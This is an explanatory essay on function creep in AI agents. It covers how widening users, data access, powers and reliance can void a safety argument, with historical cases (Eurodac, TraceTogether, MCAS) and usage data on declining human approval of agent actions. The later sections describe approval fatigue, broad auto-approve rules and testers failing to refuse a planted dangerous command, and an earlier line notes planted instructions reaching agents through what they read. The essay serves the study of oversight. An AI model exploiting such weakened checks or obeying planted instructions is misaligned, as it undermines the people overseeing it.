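# Function creep in AI agents and safety arguments that assume a fixed context

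## What are function creep and context-bound safety arguments?

Function creep is a gradual change in what people use a system for, who uses it or what powers it has, until its use differs from the one they first accepted. The term is common in writing on surveillance and databases. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* gives the everyday example of a system that controls which workers may enter a company's grounds. The employer can later use it to track attendance or detect whether people are wearing face masks.

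AI agents are open to the same kind of change. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. Before an organisation starts using one, somebody usually decides that it is safe enough for a particular job, with certain users, certain files and a certain amount of human checking. That decision rests on a safety argument, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Problems arise when the use later changes and nobody revisits the argument.

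### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase "function creep", but for a long time none of them analysed it. In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

"Transformative" means a change in kind. An entry system that the employer extends to a second building is still an entry system. But if managers start using its records to see who comes in late, it becomes a tool for supervising staff, even though the hardware is the same.

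"Imperceptibly" describes the transformation, which can go unnoticed even when every step is in plain view. Managers may announce each change in a memo, but people miss that the changes add up to something different in kind, or as Koops puts it, that a change which looks linear is not. The word "creep" also suggests stealth and uncanniness, which Koops lists among its connotations along with slowness and invisibility, but the definition doesn't require anyone to hide anything.

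"Contestable" follows from the other two, hence the "therewith". People would normally want to argue about a transformative change before it happened, and here they had no chance to. The change isn't necessarily wrong. Nobody has had to defend tracking attendance at the gate yet, but it might turn out to be defensible.

This is also why the term is pejorative. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by two sources of concern: the new function itself, and the failure to acknowledge it as a transformation that calls for discussion. An employer who openly proposes attendance tracking, hears the objections and gets agreement has changed what the system is for, but "creep" seems the wrong word. Other authors use the term more loosely. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009), a study of forensic DNA databases, applies it to changes in how a technology is used, especially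 additions, without implying blame. This looser sense is too broad for judging safety because it would include every harmless new use.

Kornweitz objects to the whole framing. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems so that others can repurpose them, so a new use is normal, and calling it a deviation assumes that somebody has the standing to say what the "proper" activity was. This is a good objection, and it applies more strongly to AI agents than to factory gates because the model inside an agent is usually general-purpose. The objection is weaker where a safety argument exists, because the baseline is then whatever use the argument named. One can check whether the present use still matches that baseline without settling what the agent is really for. It is still fair to ask who chose the baseline and who had no say in it.

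### What a safety argument contains

A safety case is a formal, structured safety argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry adopted the first safety cases in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The definition quoted in the paper ties the claim of safety to "a given application in a given operating environment", which makes the argument context-bound. Without that limit, the argument would have to show that the system is safe wherever anyone uses it, a claim no finite set of tests could support.

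*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also includes the scope, which is the range of conditions under which the case holds and is very important for function creep.

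Suppose a company wants an AI agent to help with invoices. Twenty finance staff will use it. The agent can read one folder of invoices, and it drafts both payment entries and replies to queries. A person checks every draft before it is entered or sent. The company tests the agent on last year's invoices and finds that it makes mistakes, but that the finance staff catch them.

The claim is that the agent is safe enough for this job, and the evidence is the trial. The argument connecting them is roughly that the agent will sometimes be wrong, but someone who knows invoices will catch each error before it costs money. The agent also reads only the invoice folder, so it has little besides invoices to leak. This reasoning is sound for a modest tool, but it has load-bearing assumptions, meaning premises whose failure would undo the conclusion. Two of these are that a competent person looks at every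 draft and that the agent can see only the folder.

The company's whole safety argument might be a two-paragraph email from the head of finance. The developer of the underlying model may have a far more elaborate one, but the company can't simply borrow it. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to cover very broad contexts, with many users doing open-ended things, and their paper is about catastrophic risks. Even a good argument that members of the public can't cause a catastrophe with a model doesn't show that the model will pay the right supplier. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can assess a system's safety apart from its prompts, the documents an application retrieves, the tool interfaces and the way people work with the system, because all of these shape its behaviour.

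Safety engineers have long known that a system's context can change, so they maintain its safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI literature has mostly adopted the term "safety case" without this practice, producing arguments that a system is safe at the moment of release. This criticism is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who explicitly say that developers should keep updating the case after deployment. But developers can easily neglect a safety case after launch if they wrote it to support the launch decision.

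### The five parts of a deployment context

An agent's deployment context consists of who uses it, what it can read, what it can do, who checks it and what others rely on it for.

Function creep is familiar from older systems. *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places* (Brey, 2004) describes four ways police face-recognition cameras could acquire new functions, through a wider database, a wider purpose, new users, or new kinds of place. Brey thought some function creep was almost inevitable with any new technology. He asked developers and users to prevent its "undesirable forms", which suggests he did not object to all of it.

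But an agent can do much more by itself than a camera can. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard inventory of what an agent has the authority to do. Its questions for security reviewers include what the agent can do without a human, which external systems it can affect, and what sensitive data it can see or remember. The questions cover reading, acting and checking quite well, but none is about who gives the agent its instructions, which is one reason to keep "who uses it" as a separate part.

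Checking should be considered separately because it can weaken while everything else stays the same. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Markus Naarttijärvi describes this pattern in Swedish surveillance law. A 2007 act let the security service put a person under preventive surveillance only if there were particular reasons to assume that this individual would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation found this standard hard to meet in practice, so in 2015 a looser test of "significant risk" replaced it, with a lower bar still for people tied to a suspect organisation. The purpose had hardly changed, so Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback rather than function creep. The distinction matters less for a safety argument, because an argument that relied on the old check fails either way.

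Reliance is the hardest part to see because it can change without anyone changing the agent's settings. Suppose the finance director starts building the monthly cash forecast on the agent's drafts. The agent does the same work as before, but its mistakes can now affect the forecast. Reliance also reduces checking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, observes that users decide what to stop checking and how long to leave an agent unattended based on their expectation that it will behave as it did before.

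### The office agent widens

Back at the invented company, the trial goes well and other departments ask for access. Over some months the company makes five changes.

| Step | What the company changes | Main part of the context affected | What else shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 400 employees may use the agent | Who uses it | Most people checking drafts no longer work in finance |
| 2 | The agent may read employees' email | What it can read | Anyone who can email an employee can put text in front of the agent |
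| 3 | The agent may send email | What it can do | People who receive its messages start to act on them |
| 4 | A web form lets suppliers question the agent directly | Who uses it | Suppliers rely on its answers about when they will be paid |
| 5 | The agent makes payments under 500 euros without approval | What it can do and who checks it | Suppliers rely on it for the money itself |

The agent started as a drafting aid for twenty specialists and ended up corresponding with outsiders and paying them. If someone had proposed that final version to the head of finance on the first day, it would have needed a different safety argument, and the head of finance might well have rejected it. Yet it is hard to identify the step at which the agent became a different thing. Step 5 is the obvious candidate, partly because it both adds a new power and removes a check. But step 2, which looks like a convenience,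 had already invalidated one of the two assumptions on which the original argument rested. A sensible reviewer might still approve each step.

The steps also interact. When the company let the agent read staff email, only employees could give it instructions. After step 4, suppliers can too, and the agent still has access to the email. Nobody decided that an agent that takes questions from suppliers should be able to read staff inboxes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes this as a failure to maintain authorisation over time, in which a permission stays available after the conditions it was given under have changed, and nobody renews it, narrows it or hands the decision back to the user.

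### Changes of context and changes of model

The model can stay exactly the same through all five steps. Training fixes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, but a deployed language model can respond quite differently to new instructions and new material without any change to those numbers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. According to *Context Scaling* (2026), after a model has passed its safety evaluation, planted instructions can reach it through the material it reads, errors can spread from one session to the next through its stored memory, and poor separation between customers can leak private information. The paper treats parameter updates as a separate source of trouble.

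Conversely, suppose the company had made none of the five changes, but the model's supplier had replaced the model with a new version. The twenty people, the folder and the checking would be the same, but the trial on last year's invoices would be evidence about a model that the company no longer uses. The new version may well be better, but it might make kinds of mistakes that finance staff are less good at catching. Lee and colleagues note that such updates can arrive without notice and outside the control of the organisation running the system, so the organisation can't freeze the configuration it assessed the way aircraft makers freeze certified software.

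Either kind of change can void a safety argument. Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a safety case to state which changes to the system (such as further training after release) and to the deployment context (such as wider access) the case already covers, and which would call for an updated case. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on governing changes to AI systems under the EU's AI Act, uses the term "assessed trustworthiness envelope" for the changes that assessors foresaw and accepted in advance, and which therefore don't trigger a new assessment.

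The two kinds are not always easy to separate. Lee and colleagues list expanded tool access, alongside retraining, as a way an AI system evolves, but in the five-part scheme a new tool changes what the agent can do and so belongs to the context. An agent's memory is even harder to classify, because it can alter behaviour although nobody has retrained the model or changed a setting. For the office agent, the practical difference is who makes the change. The supplier releases a new model version, perhaps with a version number and release notes. An administrator inside the company grants access to the staff's email, and may never have seen the email from the head of finance explaining why the agent was safe.

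## How did earlier systems outgrow what they were approved for?

The office agent is invented, but older systems have changed in similar ways, and laws, parliamentary records and accident investigations document each step. Eurodac is an EU fingerprint database, TraceTogether was Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing system, and MCAS is flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. None of them is an AI agent, though MCAS comes closest because it could move part of an aircraft without the pilots' approval.

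### Eurodac

The EU passed the first Eurodac law in December 2000, and the database began operating in January 2003. It was built to help apply the Dublin rules, which decide which country must examine an asylum claim. This is often the country where the applicant first entered the EU. If Greek border guards fingerprinted someone who later applies in Germany, a search of Eurodac will find those prints, even if the applicant doesn't mention having come through Greece.

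The first big change came in 2013, when a new regulation gave police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, the right to search Eurodac from July 2015 when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Officers had to search their national fingerprint databases first and have reasonable grounds to think a Eurodac search would help. The European Commission proposed the change, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on privacy, had objected in 2012 that the Commission hadn't shown the police needed this access.

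Police access to Eurodac affected people who were already in the database, because it keeps an asylum applicant's fingerprints for up to ten years. A person who applied in 2010 gave fingerprints so that officials could work out which country should hear the claim. Five years later, the police could search the same fingerprints without anyone having to ask the person again.

The next overhaul took longer. The Commission published an amended proposal in 2020, and the member states' representatives endorsed the final compromise on 8 February 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Amended proposal for a Regulation*. The European Parliament and Council's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) repealed the 2013 law and set an application date in June 2026. Peers (2024), a law professor at Royal Holloway in London, compared the two texts. The old purposes were to support the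 Dublin system and to give the police some access. The new text adds general support for the asylum system and help with resettlement, which means bringing refugees to the EU from countries outside it.

| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purposes | Dublin rules | Dublin rules and police searches | Both of these, plus wider asylum support, resettlement and identifying people staying illegally |
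| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Storage for asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage for people caught crossing the border illegally | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |
| People found staying illegally | Compared but not stored | Compared but not stored | Stored for 5 years |

Not every change was an expansion. The 2013 law shortened one storage period, and the 2024 law kept the ten-year period for asylum applicants. But Université Côte d'Azur's guide to the old and new rules lists a new category for people brought ashore after search and rescue operations. The new rules also add a security flag, which lets authorities record that a person poses a threat to a member state.

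The lower age limit came with safeguards. Trained officials must take the data in a child-friendly way. If officials are unsure whether a child is under six and have no proof of age, they must treat the child as under six, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Eurodac Regulation*. A representative or another trained person should accompany any child who arrives alone.

There is a strong case for calling this lawful revision rather than function creep. Parliament and the Council are presumably the bodies entitled to change what an EU database is for. Elected legislators decided every step, critics had years to object, and nobody hid the result. The full official title of the 2024 regulation names both the identification of people staying illegally and searches by police and Europol. EU law also lets legislators authorise some reuses of personal data that would otherwise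 fail the GDPR's test of compatibility with the original purpose.

One reason to call it creep is that each new law replaced the previous one but kept the database and added to it. In 2013 legislators debated whether police should be able to search an existing asylum database. By 2024 police were already searching it, and legislators were debating which further people and data to add. Nobody in 2000 had to defend a register that let police across Europe search the faces and fingerprints of people as young as six. The people with the most at stake were mostly foreigners who couldn't vote, so open debate among legislators gave them little protection.

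On Koops's definition, "creep" doesn't fit any single step well, because the legislators openly acknowledged each new function. It fits the whole change from 2000 to 2024 better, because they never held a vote comparing the system at the end with the one at the start. The open procedure did require somebody to write down each new use before it began, which gave the Data Protection Supervisor and others a text to object to. No such text exists when an administrator gives an office agent access to email.

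### TraceTogether

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020 as a phone app and later added a wearable token. The devices exchanged Bluetooth signals with others nearby so that health officials could find people who had been close to someone who tested positive. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the Smart Nation programme, assured the public that the data was only for contact tracing.

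On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament, Christopher De Souza, asked whether the police would use TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code already empowered the police to obtain any data for such investigations, including TraceTogether data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021).

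The power was broad. Under the relevant section, quoted in Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*, an officer can order somebody to hand over computer data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable for any investigation". TraceTogether's privacy statement changed on the same day as Tan's reply. According to *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the disclosure also covered SafeEntry, the national system for checking in at buildings, and BluePass, a contact-tracing device for migrant workers.

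Tan also described safeguards, which included letting only authorised officers see the data, using it only for authorised purposes and storing it securely (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2021). These measures protect the data from curious officials and thieves, but not from a police officer with a valid order, because the Code authorises that officer's purpose.

The next day Balakrishnan told Parliament that the police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said that the police would restrict themselves to "very serious offences". Baharudin (2021) reported in *The Straits Times* that Shanmugam conceded this limit was not in the legislation and would depend on police discretion. An earlier promise about the data had just failed, and for the moment the new limit was also only a promise.

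On 8 January 2021, Singapore's government admitted that it had been wrong not to say that the Code applied to TraceTogether, and promised a law (*Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, on the website of the digital ministry, MDDI). It brought the bill to Parliament on 1 February under a certificate of urgency, which allows a bill to pass faster than usual (MDDI, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). Parliament passed it the following day.

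The law limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. MustShareNews's *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* notes that the limit also covered SafeEntry data. In his closing speech on the bill, Tan added two internal checks. Only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, although the Code itself allows a sergeant to make such orders. The Criminal Investigation Department would also have to approve every request.

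Neither TraceTogether nor the Code had changed. The devices exchanged the same signals, and the government held the same records. The police could have demanded the data in June 2020, on the day of the assurance, so this was not a gradual expansion like Eurodac's. The assurance failed because it described what the government meant to do with the data and left out a power that another part of the government already had. As a safety argument, it depended on the assumption that nobody outside contact tracing could get the data. A criminal lawyer could have tested that assumption quickly, but it could not be tested by inspecting the app, however carefully.

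The February law tightened the rules that had applied in January, because it stopped the police from using the data to investigate most crimes. But it was looser than what Balakrishnan had said in June, because it gave the police permanent access for the remaining crimes. A person who had started carrying the token because of the June assurance could reasonably see the law as confirmation that the promise no longer held.

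The government didn't think it should have kept the original promise. According to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021), Balakrishnan took "full responsibility" for the error but said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work. Tan gave Parliament examples and asked whether members would really want the police to ignore the information in such cases, which is hard to defend when the example is a murder and the data is already stored.

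But the data existed only because people had agreed to carry the devices. In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, Gerald Giam, an opposition member of parliament, worried that police access could lower the adoption rate and so hinder the fight against the pandemic. Tan had the easier side of the debate because he could point to an actual murder case, while Giam was making a prediction. Giam was still right that how data is used can affect whether people provide it. Tan's examples each cover a single use of data that had already been collected, so they can't be used to estimate how many people would refuse to take part once they knew about all the uses.

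### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle less smoothly at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the aircraft's tail.

The fullest account of how MCAS grew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and when both the angle of attack and the G-force passed a threshold, conditions that airliners rarely meet. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

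Then Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the head of the MAX programme and its chief engineer approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A single activation could now use about 60 percent of the stabiliser's 4.2-degree nose-down range, up from 14 percent. MCAS also had to work in slow flight without a high G-force, so Boeing removed that requirement, and a reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to set it off.

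The redesign also gave pilots a larger part in keeping the aircraft safe. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, explains that MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. At that rate, the old limit would have stopped the movement after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. The new limit would stop it only after nine, leaving the pilot as the only protection in the seconds between.

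The panel found no studies to support the reaction times this reasoning relied on, and Boeing had some evidence against them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a November 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 on, but never passed it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, because no rule specifically required it to.

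The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the system's expansion to low speeds. Indonesian investigators later found that the 2.5-degree limit allowed far more stabiliser movement than the original safety assessment specified (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Boeing did review its internal hazard assessment after the change, but it kept the rating of "major", one step below "hazardous". A higher rating would have required deeper analysis and, usually, a second sensor.

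Parts of the FAA did know, but not the engineers whose judgement depended on the information. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators of the expanded range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had watched the new version in test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general partly confirmed this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing never sent the agency documents detailing it.

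About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The committee could not establish whether he knew about the approval. The FAA official who granted the request later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. Leaving the old MCAS out of the manual was easy to defend because it was weak and rarely active. The official was in effect deciding about that version, but the aircraft would fly with the redesigned one.

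Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees warned of a "greater certification and training impact" if the company presented MCAS as a new function, and agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considers this a strategy to play down MCAS. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and called it new. Both accounts can be true, because a company can mention a system often and still imply that it needs no special attention.

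The FAA might have caught the discrepancy if it had closely reviewed the safety analyses itself. It had originally kept responsibility for approving two important ones, but it handed the first to Boeing in December 2016 and the second in January 2017. By then it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to the company. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. On 10 March 2019, false sensor data triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

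The expansion of MCAS was probably necessary for the accidents to happen as they did, though it was not the only cause. Indonesia's investigators also faulted Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and the Florida company that had supplied the sensor. The original MCAS needed a high G-force to activate, which an airliner doesn't normally experience in a steady climb, so a bad reading from one angle sensor should not have triggered it. The expansion also raised the limit per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were enough to push the stabiliser all the way down, instead of seven.

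Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, with limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX design reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without adequately checking that they still applied. After the crashes, Boeing moved back towards the tanker's design. It told AIN (2020), an aviation news service, that a single sensor could no longer activate MCAS and that MCAS could no longer activate repeatedly.

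The official reviews largely agree that nobody broke the certification rules. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's own draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". This was possible partly because the process relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing didn't list MCAS among them, so the FAA didn't focus on it, according to The Columbian's report on the audit. The international panel described a change "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from examining its possible consequences.

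Unlike Eurodac, MCAS grew before its approval. It had already outgrown its safety assessment when the regulator certified the aircraft, a year after the redesign. This suggests that an approval date is a poor guide to what the regulator had examined.

### New users and new powers

The expansion of Eurodac and TraceTogether changed who could use the information they held, and why. A police officer still had to run the search, read the result and decide what to do. The main risk fell on the people in the records, who had handed over their data expecting it to be used for one purpose, but it might later be used in a criminal investigation.

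The same pilots flew the aircraft, and MCAS was still meant to make it handle properly, but the software gained the authority to do more by itself and in more situations. Its mistakes took effect within seconds. No official checked the sensor readings before the software moved the stabiliser, so a pilot could intervene only once the aircraft was already diving.

The office agent's scope grew in both ways. Opening it to suppliers resembles giving police access to Eurodac, because one group can now reach information that another group supplied for a different purpose. Letting it make payments under 500 euros is closer to the MCAS redesign. The finance department might reasonably accept the 500-euro cap if the agent makes one payment at a time, but like MCAS's 2.5-degree stabiliser limit, the cap does little to restrict the total if the agent can act repeatedly.

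Some of these changes were also easier to detect than others. The MCAS redesign changed a number from 0.6 to 2.5, and anyone who compared the new design with the old safety assessment would have seen it. Eurodac's new purposes are in its published laws. Comparing TraceTogether's settings in June 2020 and January 2021 would have shown no change, because the power that undid the promise was in the Criminal Procedure Code.

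## How do AI agent deployments widen after launch?

An AI agent's deployment can widen without any decision by the organisation that first judged it safe, whereas legislators voted on each extension of Eurodac and two senior people at Boeing approved the redesign of MCAS. A user can turn off a prompt or try a new kind of task, and the vendor can change a default setting for everyone. The best public measurements come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has studied how people use its coding agent.

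### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, an agent for writing and running software, and from Anthropic's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. For the API, the researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message. They couldn't inspect the data by hand because of privacy constraints, so they had Claude classify it and checked the results against internal data where they could.

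In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, so a company that tracked only typical turns would have missed the growth in the longest ones. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that regular users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work.

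Users also changed how they supervised the agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approve, which let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

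The API data also show less human involvement in harder tasks. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

### Does checking decay or change form?

Anthropic thinks people change how they check an agent as they get used to it, though these numbers could also mean that they stop checking. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

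The rise in interruptions is evidence for Anthropic's view, since people who had stopped watching would have no reason to interrupt. But many interruptions are not safety checks. The most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more steering anyway. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summed up the result less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

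Part of the rise in auto-approve use from 20% to 40% may also reflect which users reach 750 sessions. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who got that far by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to use auto-approve from the start. If so, individual users changed their habits less than the curve suggests.

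*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, provides a partly independent check on Anthropic's study. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and looked at the Claude Code sessions separately to allow a comparison.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
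| 99.9th-percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to about 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent writes |
| Questions from the agent | More frequent than interruptions | Less frequent than interruptions, at about 3% of turns |

Both studies found that a few turns run for most of an hour. Their results differ on how often the agent stops to ask questions, which matters because Anthropic treats these pauses as an important kind of oversight. The Stanford sample consists of early adopters working in public, so the difference may come from the population studied, but a safety argument shouldn't rely on the agent's questions until somebody explains the difference.

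Baumann and colleagues also found that users objected after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent or reporting a failure once its turn had finished. This supports Anthropic's view that people are still paying attention. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, yet the code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Users evidently noticed when the agent hadn't done what they wanted, but code can work as they intended and still contain a security flaw.

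Users also need a product that lets them step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents. In five of them, including two of the five browser agents, users could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. Twelve gave no information about usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit.

Experienced programmers seem to check an agent's work differently, and they probably also check it less. For many safety arguments, it hardly matters which effect is larger. A user who interrupts an agent instead of approving its actions beforehand steps in only after it has started. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but if an office agent has paid the wrong supplier, somebody has to ask for the money back. An argument that relies on a person approving every action fails in any session where the user has turned approvals off.

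### What the usage data leave out

Anthropic's figures come from one vendor. Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier to trust an agent and to catch its mistakes. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort, so users there might hand over control more slowly or supervise differently.

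The trend was also short-lived, with the longest turns becoming somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

About 80% of tool calls in the API data came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. But Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into a session. It can see an instruction to make a trade without knowing whether the trade is real, what the agent did just before, or whether someone at the customer's company reviews it afterwards. It believes many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. So the model's developer can't see much of the deployment context, even with access to the traffic.

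Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined what people used Claude Code for in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were managers, salespeople and lawyers.

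This is closer to function creep than the longer turns are. An employer might have approved Claude Code for programmers to fix bugs, with other programmers reviewing the changes. If the sales department then uses it to analyse customer data, the employer's reasons for trusting it may no longer apply, even though nobody has given it a new permission. The study can't show how often this happens within one company, because it reports shares of all sessions and some of the change must come from new customers.

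### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks for approval too often, people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission prompts are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is more suggestive of carelessness, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

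Planting a bad request to see who notices would be more informative. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with the software blocking the planted action before it can take effect. The paper explains that they matter because, if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at stake, so people may do better in their real jobs. But the refusal rate fell during the sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The artificial setting doesn't explain that decline as easily, because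 it was the same throughout.

Many users had been removing the approval prompts themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, someone tired of approving Python scripts can allow all of them, even though a Python script can do nearly anything, including deleting files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

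These figures record what users did. Industry surveys that ask managers whether their companies' agents have excess permissions are much weaker evidence. The answers depend on what each manager has noticed and what they count as excess. Excess is hard to judge if nobody has written down what the agent needs. Companies that sell permission controls also have an interest in publishing alarming results.

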